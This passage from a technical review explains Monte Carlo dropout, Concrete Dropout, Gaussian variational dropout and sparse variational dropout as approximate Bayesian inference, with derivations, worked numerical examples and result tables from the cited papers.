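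The cancer results are less conclusive. The Gaussian prior had the best ECE and the worst NLL, so its ranking depends on the score. Each of the three models with shrinkage priors classified 110 of the 114 cases correctly, three more than the model with the Gaussian prior.

The last two columns concern adversarial inputs. Arnstad and colleagues attacked each sampled network with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input feature by a small amount in the direction that increases the loss. "Safe" means the attack changed the predicted class in none of the sampled networks, and "unsafe" means it did so in all of them. Networks with shrinkage priors had far fewer unsafe outcomes than those with the Gaussian prior. However, the fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and an attacker who takes many small steps usually finds more failures. The attack also targeted each sampled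 network separately rather than the averaged prediction that a user would see. Arnstad and colleagues leave much larger networks to future work, and say these may need other sampling methods or substantially more computation.

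## The view that dropout masks sample an approximate posterior

Gal and Ghahramani assign the dropout masks to the variational posterior. If the masks instead belong to the prior, MC dropout ignores any information the data contain about them. In Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation, training fits the variational posterior by adjusting the weights that the masks multiply, so anyone who has trained a network with dropout would already have an approximate posterior. Running the network several times with different masks would show its epistemic uncertainty, with no retraining or change to the architecture.

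### A weight matrix with rows switched off

Let $M$ be the matrix of learned weights between two layers, with row $m_j$ holding the outgoing weights of unit $j$. The variational posterior $q$ is the distribution of

$$W = \Xi M, \qquad \Xi = \mathrm{diag}(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n), \qquad \xi_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p).$$

Under $q$, row $j$ of $W$ equals $m_j$ with probability $1-p$ and is zero with probability $p$. Both $M$ and the drop rate $p$ are parameters of $q$, but training adjusts only $M$, and Gal and Ghahramani set $p$ by hand. This $q$ needs no more parameters than the network already has, whereas a separate Gaussian for every weight would double the number by requiring a mean and a variance for each.

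Under the prior, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the prior length scale. A large $l$ favours small weights, and so smooth functions that change slowly with the input. For regression, the model also assumes that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise precision.

### From the ELBO to the dropout loss

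Maximising the ELBO means minimising its negative, which for $N$ training examples is

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\,\lVert y_i - f(x_i; W)\rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) + \text{const},$$

where $f(x; W)$ is now the output of the whole network. The expectation has no closed form in a deep network, so Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one random set of masks per example. This estimate is unbiased, and computing it is exactly what a dropout training step does.

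The KL term needs cruder approximations. A point mass has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the two point masses on each row with narrow Gaussians of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$q(w_j) = (1-p)\,\mathcal{N}(m_j, \sigma^2 I) + p\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The divergence from this mixture to the prior has no closed form either. For a row of $d$ weights they use

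$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\lVert m_j\rVert^2 + \frac{d}{2}\big(l^2\sigma^2 - \log(l^2\sigma^2) - 1\big) - H(p),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of one mask. *KL condition*, an appendix to Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives the proof. In a row with many weights, the two Gaussians hardly overlap, so the entropy of the mixture is the entropy of one component plus $H(p)$. The proof assumes that the means of the components differ by a random Gaussian vector, and nothing guarantees this for trained weights. But the assumption does little damage. Even if training shrinks a row to zero, so that the two components coincide, the formula is wrong by only $H(p)$, which is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

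The width $\sigma$ is more troublesome because the middle term goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero, which critics of the Bayesian interpretation emphasize. Gal and Ghahramani suggest a nonzero value such as $10^{-33}$, for which $\log\sigma$ is about −76 and the added noise is too small to matter on a computer. With $\sigma$, $l$ and $p$ fixed, the second and third terms are constants and do not affect how training changes $M$.

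Only the first term remains. Dividing everything by $\tau N$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert M\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the output for example $i$ under one random set of masks. This is ordinary dropout training with weight decay $\lambda$. For classification, the cross-entropy loss replaces the squared error and $\tau$ is 1. Gaussian multiplicative noise fits the same scheme with a different $q$.

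The derivation is strong evidence about the training procedure, since the two objectives lead to the same updates of $M$, but it is much weaker evidence about the quality of the posterior. The approximating family can only switch learned rows on and off, so even its closest member may be far from the true posterior. For example, if a network has a single input feature with a drop rate of 0.5, half of the sampled networks ignore the input. In *Uncertainty Quality*, another part of the thesis, Gal notes that one might not want a posterior to behave like this, and sets the drop rate of the first layer to zero.

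### The link to deep Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani originally presented dropout as approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function states how closely the values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are related. They choose

$$c(x,x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,g(w^{\top}x+b)\,g(w^{\top}x'+b)\,dw\,db ,$$

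where $g$ is an activation function such as ReLU. Replacing the integral with an average over $n$ random draws of $w$ and $b$ gives an approximate covariance function. Each draw acts as a hidden unit, with $w$ as its incoming weights and $b$ as its bias. A Gaussian process with this approximate covariance is the same as a one-hidden-layer network with Gaussian output weights. Feeding the output of one process into the next produces a deep Gaussian process, and the same construction then yields a deep network.

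Dropout therefore makes two approximations to the deep Gaussian process. It replaces the integral with a finite number of units, and the posterior over the weights with masked matrices. The derivation above instead leaves out the Gaussian process and treats dropout directly as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network.

The link still helps predict how the uncertainty will behave, because the activation function determines the covariance function. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict well beyond the training period. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. The usual test-time network confidently predicted an implausible value. MC dropout with ReLU units also gave a poor mean, but its uncertainty grew with distance from the data. With tanh units, which saturate, the uncertainty stayed bounded, and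 Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. Whether a dropout network shows high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on its activation function, which most engineers choose for other reasons.

### Making a prediction

The procedure for regression is short.

1. Train the network with dropout before every weight layer and with weight decay $\lambda$.
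2. Choose a length scale $l$ and compute the noise precision, $\tau = (1-p)\,l^2/(2N\lambda)$.
3. Run the new input through the network $T$ times, drawing new masks each time, to get outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$.
4. Report the predictive mean and variance:

$$\hat\mu = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \hat v = \frac1\tau + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \hat\mu^2 .$$

The predictive variance has an aleatoric part, $1/\tau$, and an epistemic part, the spread of the $T$ outputs. A classifier has no $\tau$ term, and its prediction is the average of the softmax probabilities from the $T$ passes. The passes don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

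With only two units, we can list every mask. Suppose the units output 1 and 0.5, and each has a learned outgoing weight of 2, so they contribute 2 and 1 to the prediction when kept. Let the drop rate be 0.2.

| Mask of unit 1 | Mask of unit 2 | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The mean is 0.64 × 3 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 2.4. The mean square is 0.64 × 9 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 6.56, so the epistemic variance is 6.56 − 2.4² = 0.8. With 1,000 training examples, $l = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.00008$, $\tau = 0.8/0.16 = 5$ and the noise variance is 0.2. The total variance is 1, so the prediction is 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.

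The formula for $\tau$ connects settings that engineers usually choose separately. If the data set doubles to 2,000 examples and $\lambda$ stays the same, $\tau$ falls to 2.5 and the implied noise variance rises to 0.4, although nothing about the labels has changed. To keep the noise level constant, $\lambda$ has to be proportional to $1/N$. Doubling $l$ multiplies $\tau$ by four. Ordinary training doesn't provide a value for $l$, so a network's weight decay alone doesn't determine its noise level. The formula also depends on the software, because PyTorch's rescaling moves the factor $1-p$ from the numerator of $\lambda$ to the denominator.

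Many existing networks use dropout only before their last layers. MC dropout still works on them, but it treats the earlier weights as known exactly, so it misses uncertainty about the features those layers compute.

### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani's main quantitative test used ten regression data sets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and drop rates of 0.05 or 0.005, and chose $\tau$ by its log-likelihood on validation data. They compared dropout with Alex Graves's 2011 variational inference method and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), a 2015 method that also keeps a distribution over every weight. Most results are averages over 20 random splits of the data. In the table, NLL is the negative log of the predictive density, and lower values are better throughout.

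| Data set | Examples | RMSE: Graves | RMSE: PBP | RMSE: dropout | NLL: Graves | NLL: PBP | NLL: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 3.43 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 3.39 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.89 |

Dropout had the best NLL on all ten data sets, and another method had a lower RMSE only on Yacht. This was an impressive result for a technique that most engineers already used, and it explains much of the method's popularity.

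It is less clear how much the masks contributed. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the Boston experiment with a drop rate of zero, the NLL was 2.59, almost the same as PBP's 2.57. A single network with a well-chosen noise level therefore nearly matched the specialised method, and adding the masks improved the NLL by 0.13. Gal also reports that Thang Bui and colleagues later ran the same tests with more methods. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which samples weights by adding noise to the training updates, beat dropout on five data sets and lost on the other five. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampler that comes closer to the exact posterior, performed best on average.

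For classification, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with a drop rate of 0.5 before the last layer. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in 12 steps and ran each version through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the logits for different digits overlapped from pass to pass, and the softmax probability of a single class ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A person could use that spread to decide whether to check the image. But the demonstration uses only one rotated digit and does not measure how often a high spread coincides with an error.

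The reinforcement learning experiment used dropout uncertainty to guide exploration. An agent moved around a simulated two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing reward for reaching green ones. The standard agent used epsilon-greedy exploration, which takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling. Before each action, it drew one set of masks at a drop rate of 0.1 and took the action with the highest estimated value under the sampled network. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training after the initial random phase, while the standard agent needed 175. But after about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent stopped improving. Gal and Ghahramani explain that it was still making random moves when the standard agent had almost stopped exploring.

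Averaging over masks can also improve accuracy. In *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal took three published networks for CIFAR-10 and compared the usual test-time approximation with the average of 100 passes through the same weights. Averaging lowered the error from 10.43 to 10.27 per cent for the first network, from 9.37 to 9.32 for the second, and from 7.95 to 7.71 for the third. About 20 passes were enough for a clear gain on the third. The same kind of network showed no improvement on ImageNet, which is much larger and has many more classes. The gain was larger when dropout followed every layer of a LeNet, including the convolutional ones. There the usual approximation performed badly, but averaging over masks with the same weights gave the lowest error of any version tested.

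Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the dropout model "is not calibrated", because its uncertainty, like that of a Gaussian process, depends on the chosen covariance function. They recommend comparing uncertainties within one model. A standard deviation of 5 indicates high uncertainty if nearly all other inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low uncertainty if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15.

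The appendix also contains an example in which MC dropout filled gaps in a record of solar irradiance. Its uncertainty increased inside the gaps, but not by enough. Variational inference often underestimates uncertainty. The divergence from $q$ to the posterior heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for missing regions that are plausible under the posterior. The fitted $q$ therefore tends to be too narrow.

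### Learning the drop rate

The dropout agent kept exploring because its drop rate stayed at 0.1 however much it learned. The two-unit example shows why this matters. Suppose the data establish beyond doubt that the correct output is 2.4. With a drop rate of 0.2, the two contributions must add up to 3, and the masks cause the least variance when each unit contributes 1.5:

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (1.5^2 + 1.5^2) = 0.72 .$$

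More data can't reduce this further, because with $n$ equal contributions the minimum is $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{2.4^2}{n}$, which depends on the drop rate and the number of units but not on the number of examples. Lowering the drop rate to 0.02 reduces the minimum for two units to about 0.06.

*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) therefore treats the drop rate as a parameter of $q$ and learns it together with the weights. Researchers had previously tried several drop rates and kept the best, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. An agent that keeps collecting data would also have to keep repeating the search.

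Once $p$ can change, the entropy term in the KL divergence is no longer a constant. For a layer with $n$ units, the part of the loss that depends on $p$ through the prior is

$$\frac1N\left[\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 - n\,H(p)\right].$$

Entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the second term pulls the drop rate towards 0.5, while the fit to the data can pull it down. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces $H(p)$ from 0.693 to 0.325. In a layer of 1,000 units, the resulting change in the entropy term worsens the objective by 0.37 per example with 1,000 examples, but by only 0.0037 with 100,000. Leaving aside the weight term, the lower rate improves the objective if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than this amount. Drop rates therefore tend to be high in wide layers and low with large data sets.

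In linear regression, a learned drop rate goes to zero as the data grows. Take one feature with mean square 1, and let $a$ be the mean squared label and $b$ the mean product of feature and label. With unlimited data the prior no longer matters, and the lowest expected squared error at drop rate $p$ is $a - (1-p)b^2$. Unless $b$ is zero, this is smallest at $p = 0$. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of the same thesis, Gal proves the corresponding result for many features, so in this case learning the drop rate gives posterior contraction.

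Learning $p$ by gradient descent runs into a difficulty, since a mask is either 0 or 1. One can generate it by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and dropping the unit if $u > 1-p$. A tiny change in $p$ then usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero. Another estimator works with discrete masks, but Gal and colleagues found its variance unmanageable. They replaced the Bernoulli mask with a continuous approximation from the Concrete distribution:

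$$\xi = 1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right).$$

The temperature $t$, which their code sets to 0.1, controls how sharp the switch is. With $p = 0.2$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a mask within about a millionth of 1, and $u = 0.9$ gives one of about 0.0003. Only draws close to 0.8 produce values in between. The formula is smooth in $p$, so backpropagation can calculate how a slightly higher drop rate would have changed the loss. Using it adds another approximation, because the likelihood term uses nearly binary masks while the KL term assumes exactly binary ones.

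Gal and colleagues tested the effect of more data by training networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on between 10 and 10,000 examples from the line $y = 2x + 8$, with noise of standard deviation 1. As the data set grew, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. The drop rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4, which is still high for a straight line and 10,000 examples, as expected from the entropy term in such wide layers.

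On MNIST, the drop rates of the first two layers went to zero with enough data, while those of the later layers changed little. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. In a task where an agent learns to balance a pendulum on a cart, both the drop rates and the epistemic uncertainty fell from one episode to the next. The agent earned about the same reward as an earlier agent with a drop rate fixed at 0.1, so the shrinking uncertainty did not by itself lead to better control.

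The gains in prediction were small too. On CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel, MC dropout's predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 67.4 per cent with learned drop rates and 67.2 per cent with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2. Gal and colleagues also report better calibration than the baselines on CamVid. On nine UCI data sets, learned and hand-tuned rates had nearly equal average ranks for log-likelihood among four methods, at 2.44 and 2.56. A two-layer deep Gaussian process, fitted by a different method, did best with an average rank of 1.44. Concrete Dropout's main practical advantage is that it saves weeks of searching for drop rates in large networks.

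It is less certain that the ELBO is a reliable guide to the drop rate. Gal and Mark van der Wilk tested this on a noisy regression problem, using networks with four layers of 1,024 units. With the noise precision set to 50, drop rates with a higher ELBO also had a higher test log-likelihood. With a precision of 10, the ELBO was higher at a drop rate of 0.5 than at zero, although zero gave better test predictions. Increasing the data a thousandfold restored the agreement, which suggests that the entropy term had dominated the ELBO because the model was too large for its data. Gal also considers that the drop rate may be a parameter of the model rather than of $q$. Each drop rate would then define a different model with a different $p(D)$, as it does for Nalisnick and colleagues, who place the drop rate in the prior.

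## Variational dropout with Gaussian noise

Concrete Dropout has to approximate the Bernoulli mask with a continuous variable. Gaussian noise is continuous from the start. Srivastava and colleagues had already reported that multiplying units by Gaussian noise with mean 1 works about as well as dropping them. A Bernoulli mask divided by its keep probability has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$, so the matching Gaussian noise has variance

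$$\alpha = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A drop rate of 0.2 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$, a rate of 0.5 to $\alpha = 1$, and a rate of 0.95 to $\alpha = 19$. In *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) interpreted the Gaussian noise as a variational posterior and learned $\alpha$ from the data. This required gradients with less random variation than existing methods gave.

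### Sampling pre-activations instead of weights

Suppose that $q$ gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, $w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{jk}, \sigma_{jk}^2)$. The standard way to estimate the ELBO draws one weight matrix for a whole minibatch of $B$ training examples. All the examples then share the same noise, so its effects do not average out. If $L_i$ is the log-likelihood of example $i$ and the training set has $N$ examples, the estimate has variance

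$$N^2\left[\frac{1}{B}\mathrm{Var}(L_i) + \frac{B-1}{B}\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L_j)\right].$$

With a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.05 and a minibatch of 1,000, the terms in the bracket are 0.001 and about 0.05. The covariance accounts for 98 per cent of the total, so a larger minibatch would hardly reduce it.

Drawing a separate weight matrix for every example removes the covariance caused by shared noise. But in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a minibatch of 1,000 would need a billion random numbers. Kingma and colleagues noticed that the weights affect the likelihood only through the pre-activations, the weighted sums that units receive before applying their activation function. If $h_{ij}$ is the output of unit $j$ on example $i$, the pre-activation $b_{ik} = \sum_j h_{ij}w_{jk}$ is a sum of independent Gaussians and is therefore Gaussian itself:

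$$b_{ik} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma_{ik}, \delta_{ik}), \qquad \gamma_{ik} = \sum_j h_{ij}\mu_{jk}, \qquad \delta_{ik} = \sum_j h_{ij}^2\sigma_{jk}^2 .$$

So one can skip sampling the weights and compute $b_{ik} = \gamma_{ik} + \sqrt{\delta_{ik}}\,\zeta_{ik}$ directly, where $\zeta_{ik}$ is a standard normal draw. This local reparameterisation trick needs one random number per example and output unit, which is a million instead of a billion.

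Suppose three units have outputs 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6 and mean weights 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, as in the first dropout example. They contribute 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6 on average to the next unit. If each weight's standard deviation is half the size of its mean, the pre-activation has mean 0.6 and variance $0.25 \times (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36) = 0.11$. Sampling the pre-activation directly from this distribution takes one draw instead of the three needed to sample the weights.

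The trick also reduces the variance of the gradient for each example. Write $\epsilon_{jk}$ for the standard normal draw behind weight $w_{jk}$. For one example, the gradient with respect to $\sigma_{jk}^2$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}\,\frac{\epsilon_{jk}h_j}{2\sigma_{jk}} \ \text{ (sampling weights)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}\,\frac{\zeta_k h_j^2}{2\sqrt{\delta_k}} \ \text{ (sampling pre-activations)}.$$

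The right-hand expression is the average of the left-hand one over all weight draws that produce the same pre-activation, so it has the same expected value and a lower variance. If 1,000 inputs contribute equally to $b_k$, then $b_k$ explains only 0.1 per cent of the variance of $\epsilon_{jk}$, and the rest is noise in the left-hand gradient.

Kingma and colleagues measured the variance on MNIST with three hidden layers and minibatches of 1,000.

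| Noise | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| One weight matrix per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No dropout noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

A training epoch took 1,635 seconds when sampling a separate weight matrix for every example and 7.4 seconds with the local reparameterization trick. The trick works for any posterior that treats the weights as independent Gaussians, and it doesn't depend on interpreting dropout as Bayesian inference.

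### The prior that Gaussian dropout implies

Multiplying a fixed weight $\mu$ by noise $\xi = 1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal, gives

$$w = \mu\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\, \alpha\mu^2).$$

Kingma and colleagues used this distribution as $q$. They tested one version with independent noise on every weight and another in which all of a unit's outgoing weights share the same noise, as in ordinary dropout. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.25, every weight has a standard deviation of half its mean, regardless of how well the data determine that weight.

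Gaussian dropout with a fixed $\alpha$ adjusts $\mu$ to maximise the expected log-likelihood and applies no other penalty. For this to maximise an ELBO, the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior must not depend on $\mu$. The density of $w$ is $q(w) = q_\xi(w/\mu)/|\mu|$, where $q_\xi$ is the density of the noise, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[\log q_\xi(\xi)] - \log|\mu| - \mathbb{E}[\log p(\mu\xi)].$$

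The log prior has to cancel the term $-\log|\mu|$. If this must hold for any amount of noise, including almost none, then $\log p(\mu)$ must equal $-\log|\mu|$ plus a constant. That leaves $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$, the log-uniform prior. Substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[\log q_\xi(\xi)] + \mathbb{E}[\log|\xi|] + \text{const},$$

which depends on $\alpha$ but not on $\mu$. A Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ would instead add

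$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\mu^2}{2s^2} - \log|\mu|,$$

which is smallest at $\mu^2 = s^2/(1+\alpha)$ and so would push small weights away from zero.

The log-uniform prior is flat on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 the same mass as the range from 1 to 10. Kingma and colleagues connect it to floating-point numbers, which computers store with a fixed number of significant digits at any scale. On this interpretation, the KL term limits how many significant digits of each weight the network can use. But the prior's total mass is infinite, so it is not a valid probability distribution, and Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) prove in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the resulting posterior generally isn't one either.

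Kingma and colleagues chose the log-uniform prior because it allows an existing training method to be interpreted as variational inference, which is an unusual reason to choose a prior. Nobody had argued beforehand that this prior describes plausible weights.

### Learning the noise level

Once $\alpha$ can change, the KL term matters because it favours more noise. The table below uses a later approximation of this term from *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017), with the constant chosen so that the divergence goes to zero as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

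| $\alpha$ | Equivalent drop rate | KL per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Lowering $\alpha$ from 20 to 0.01 is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the total log-likelihood of the training set by at least 2.91. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that is only 0.00005 per image.

The same trade-off makes the posterior contract as data is added, which a fixed $\alpha$ would prevent. When $\alpha$ is small, the KL term is about $-\tfrac12\log\alpha$ plus a constant, and noise in a useful weight lowers the log-likelihood by roughly $Nc\alpha$, where $c$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. The best value is then $\alpha = 1/(2cN)$, so doubling the data halves the noise variance, as one would expect of a posterior.

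The noise can adapt more when fewer weights share an $\alpha$. With one value per layer, every weight in the layer has the same relative noise. With one per unit, training can make an unhelpful unit noisier than other units in the layer. With one per weight, the variance $\alpha\mu^2$ can take any value, so $q$ becomes the ordinary family of independent Gaussians, and the prior is nearly all that remains specific to dropout.

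Kingma and colleagues capped $\alpha$ at 1, which corresponds to a drop rate of 0.5. Larger values made the gradients so noisy that training got stuck in poor solutions. Their polynomial approximation to the KL term was also accurate only for $\alpha$ up to 1.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with learned noise had classification error no higher than those with fixed Gaussian noise or standard dropout. The gain was largest in small networks, where the learned drop rates were much lower than in large ones. But the best results came from dividing the KL term by three, which Kingma and colleagues suggest prevented underfitting. This scaling is a reasonable engineering choice, though the objective is then no longer the ELBO for the stated prior and likelihood.

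### Sparse variational dropout

A weight with a very large $\alpha$ is almost pure noise, so a network might do just as well without it. Molchanov and colleagues removed the cap and gave every weight its own $\alpha$. They first had to fix the gradients. If $w = \mu(1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon)$, then

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial \mu} = 1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon .$$

At $\alpha = 20$ this factor has a standard deviation of about 4.5 and is negative in 41 per cent of draws, so training often moves $\mu$ the wrong way. Molchanov and colleagues instead write $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ and treat $\sigma$ as a separate parameter, from which $\alpha = \sigma^2/\mu^2$ follows. The distribution of $w$ is the same, but $\partial w/\partial\mu$ is now exactly 1. They combine this additive reparameterisation with local reparameterisation. (In convolutional layers the combination is approximate, because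 it samples each position of a filter's output independently, although all positions share the same weights.)

They also needed a KL approximation that works for every $\alpha$. Theirs is

$$-\mathrm{KL} \approx k_1\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(k_2 + k_3\log\alpha) - \tfrac12\log(1+\alpha^{-1}) - k_1,$$

with $k_1 = 0.63576$, $k_2 = 1.87320$ and $k_3 = 1.48695$. They obtained it by fitting a curve to simulated values, and its error is below 0.009 everywhere. Hron and colleagues later derived an exact formula for the gradient, which can replace the approximation.

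Linear regression with one feature shows why weights disappear. For a fixed $\alpha$, the best mean is the least-squares estimate divided by $1+\alpha$. If that estimate is 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.05 and 0.21 at $\alpha = 20$, and 0.001 and 0.03 at $\alpha = 1{,}000$. As $\alpha$ grows, the weight's distribution concentrates at zero. Automatic relevance determination achieves the same effect by tuning the prior, but here the prior stays fixed and only $q$ adapts.

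After training, Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero if its $\log\alpha$ exceeded 3, which corresponds to a drop rate of about 0.95. Large networks trained from random weights lost too many connections before learning anything useful. Starting from a network trained in the usual way solved this, and so did gradually raising the coefficient of the KL term from 0 to 1. Each pass through a layer took twice as long as usual.

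| Network | Data | Original error | Error after pruning | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68 times |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280 times |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48 times |

The best competing methods reduced the number of weights in the two LeNets by factors of 56 and 200. On CIFAR-100, Molchanov and colleagues reduced the number of weights by a factor of up to 41, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

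They also trained networks on images with random labels. Networks with Bernoulli dropout at a rate of 0.5 memorised the labels. Sparse variational dropout removed every weight and predicted the same probabilities for every image, which is the right response to labels that carry no information. When they started from a network that had already memorised the labels, it kept them, even though the training objective, the ELBO, was higher for the empty network. This is some of the best evidence that the method does more than add noise.

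The compression results carried over less well to large networks. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran more than 4,000 experiments on a Transformer for English–German translation and on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared sparse variational dropout with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights during training. On the Transformer, magnitude pruning was better when at least 80 per cent of the weights were removed. On ResNet-50, variational dropout initially matched or beat magnitude pruning, and kept accuracy above 70 per cent with less than 4 per cent of the weights, compared with 76.7 per cent for the full network. Gale and colleagues then trained the magnitude-pruned network for longer, left its first layer intact and pruned its last layer less. After these changes, variational dropout was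 better only at the highest sparsity levels.

It also needed more than twice the memory. Training ResNet-50 took about three times as many accelerator-hours as with magnitude pruning (9.75 hours on 32 accelerators, against 12.5 hours on 8). Its advantage was that it learned how many weights to keep in each layer.

### Pruning whole units

Setting scattered weights to zero saves storage but often little time, because most software still multiplies the full matrices. Removing whole units makes the matrices smaller. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, remove units using a Gaussian scale mixture in which all the weights attached to a unit share a scale. They tried a log-uniform prior on the scale and the half-Cauchy prior used in the horseshoe. They fit a variational posterior to both the scales and the individual weights, and remove a unit if its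 scale is too noisy.

In *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017), Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues learn a single value for each weight and put a distribution only on the noise that multiplies each unit. Their noise is log-normal, so it's always positive, whereas Gaussian noise with $\alpha = 1$ would flip the sign of a unit's output in 16 per cent of draws. With an untruncated log-uniform prior, the optimal log-normal noise distribution would not depend on the data at all, so they restrict both the prior and the noise distribution to a finite range. They remove a unit if the mean of its noise is smaller than its standard deviation.

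The LeNet-5 results on MNIST come from separate experiments. The unpruned network had an error of 0.9 per cent in the experiment with shared scales and 0.8 per cent in the one with log-normal noise.

| Method | Units left in each layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 20, 50, 800, 500 | 0.8–0.9% |
| Shared scale, log-uniform prior | 8, 13, 88, 13 | 1.0% |
| Shared scale, horseshoe prior | 5, 10, 76, 16 | 1.0% |
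| Log-normal noise on units | 3, 18, 284, 283 | 0.86% |

On a CPU, the network with log-normal noise ran 5.4 times as fast as the original, while the one with sparse variational dropout on single weights ran only 1.5 times as fast. Louizos and colleagues report a speed-up of about 8 times for LeNet-5 and 51 times for a VGG network on CIFAR-10. They also used the posterior variances to decide how many bits each layer's weights need, since digits that change from sample to sample carry no information.

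All of these methods require a threshold. Louizos and colleagues chose theirs by looking at the learned noise levels, which usually formed two separate clusters. *BMRS* (2024) builds on the log-normal method and removes the need to tune a threshold.

### What the experiments left out

These papers measured gradient variance, running time, classification error, sparsity and energy use. Their main experiments did not score the predicted probabilities with NLL or ECE, or test the networks on shifted data. Later papers that used variational dropout often made the same choice. For example, Do, Tran and Venkatesh (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization*, used it to perturb the weights of classifiers trained on mostly unlabelled images. They also compared classification errors, and found that variational dropout lowered the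 error of one standard method on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 2.7 percentage points.

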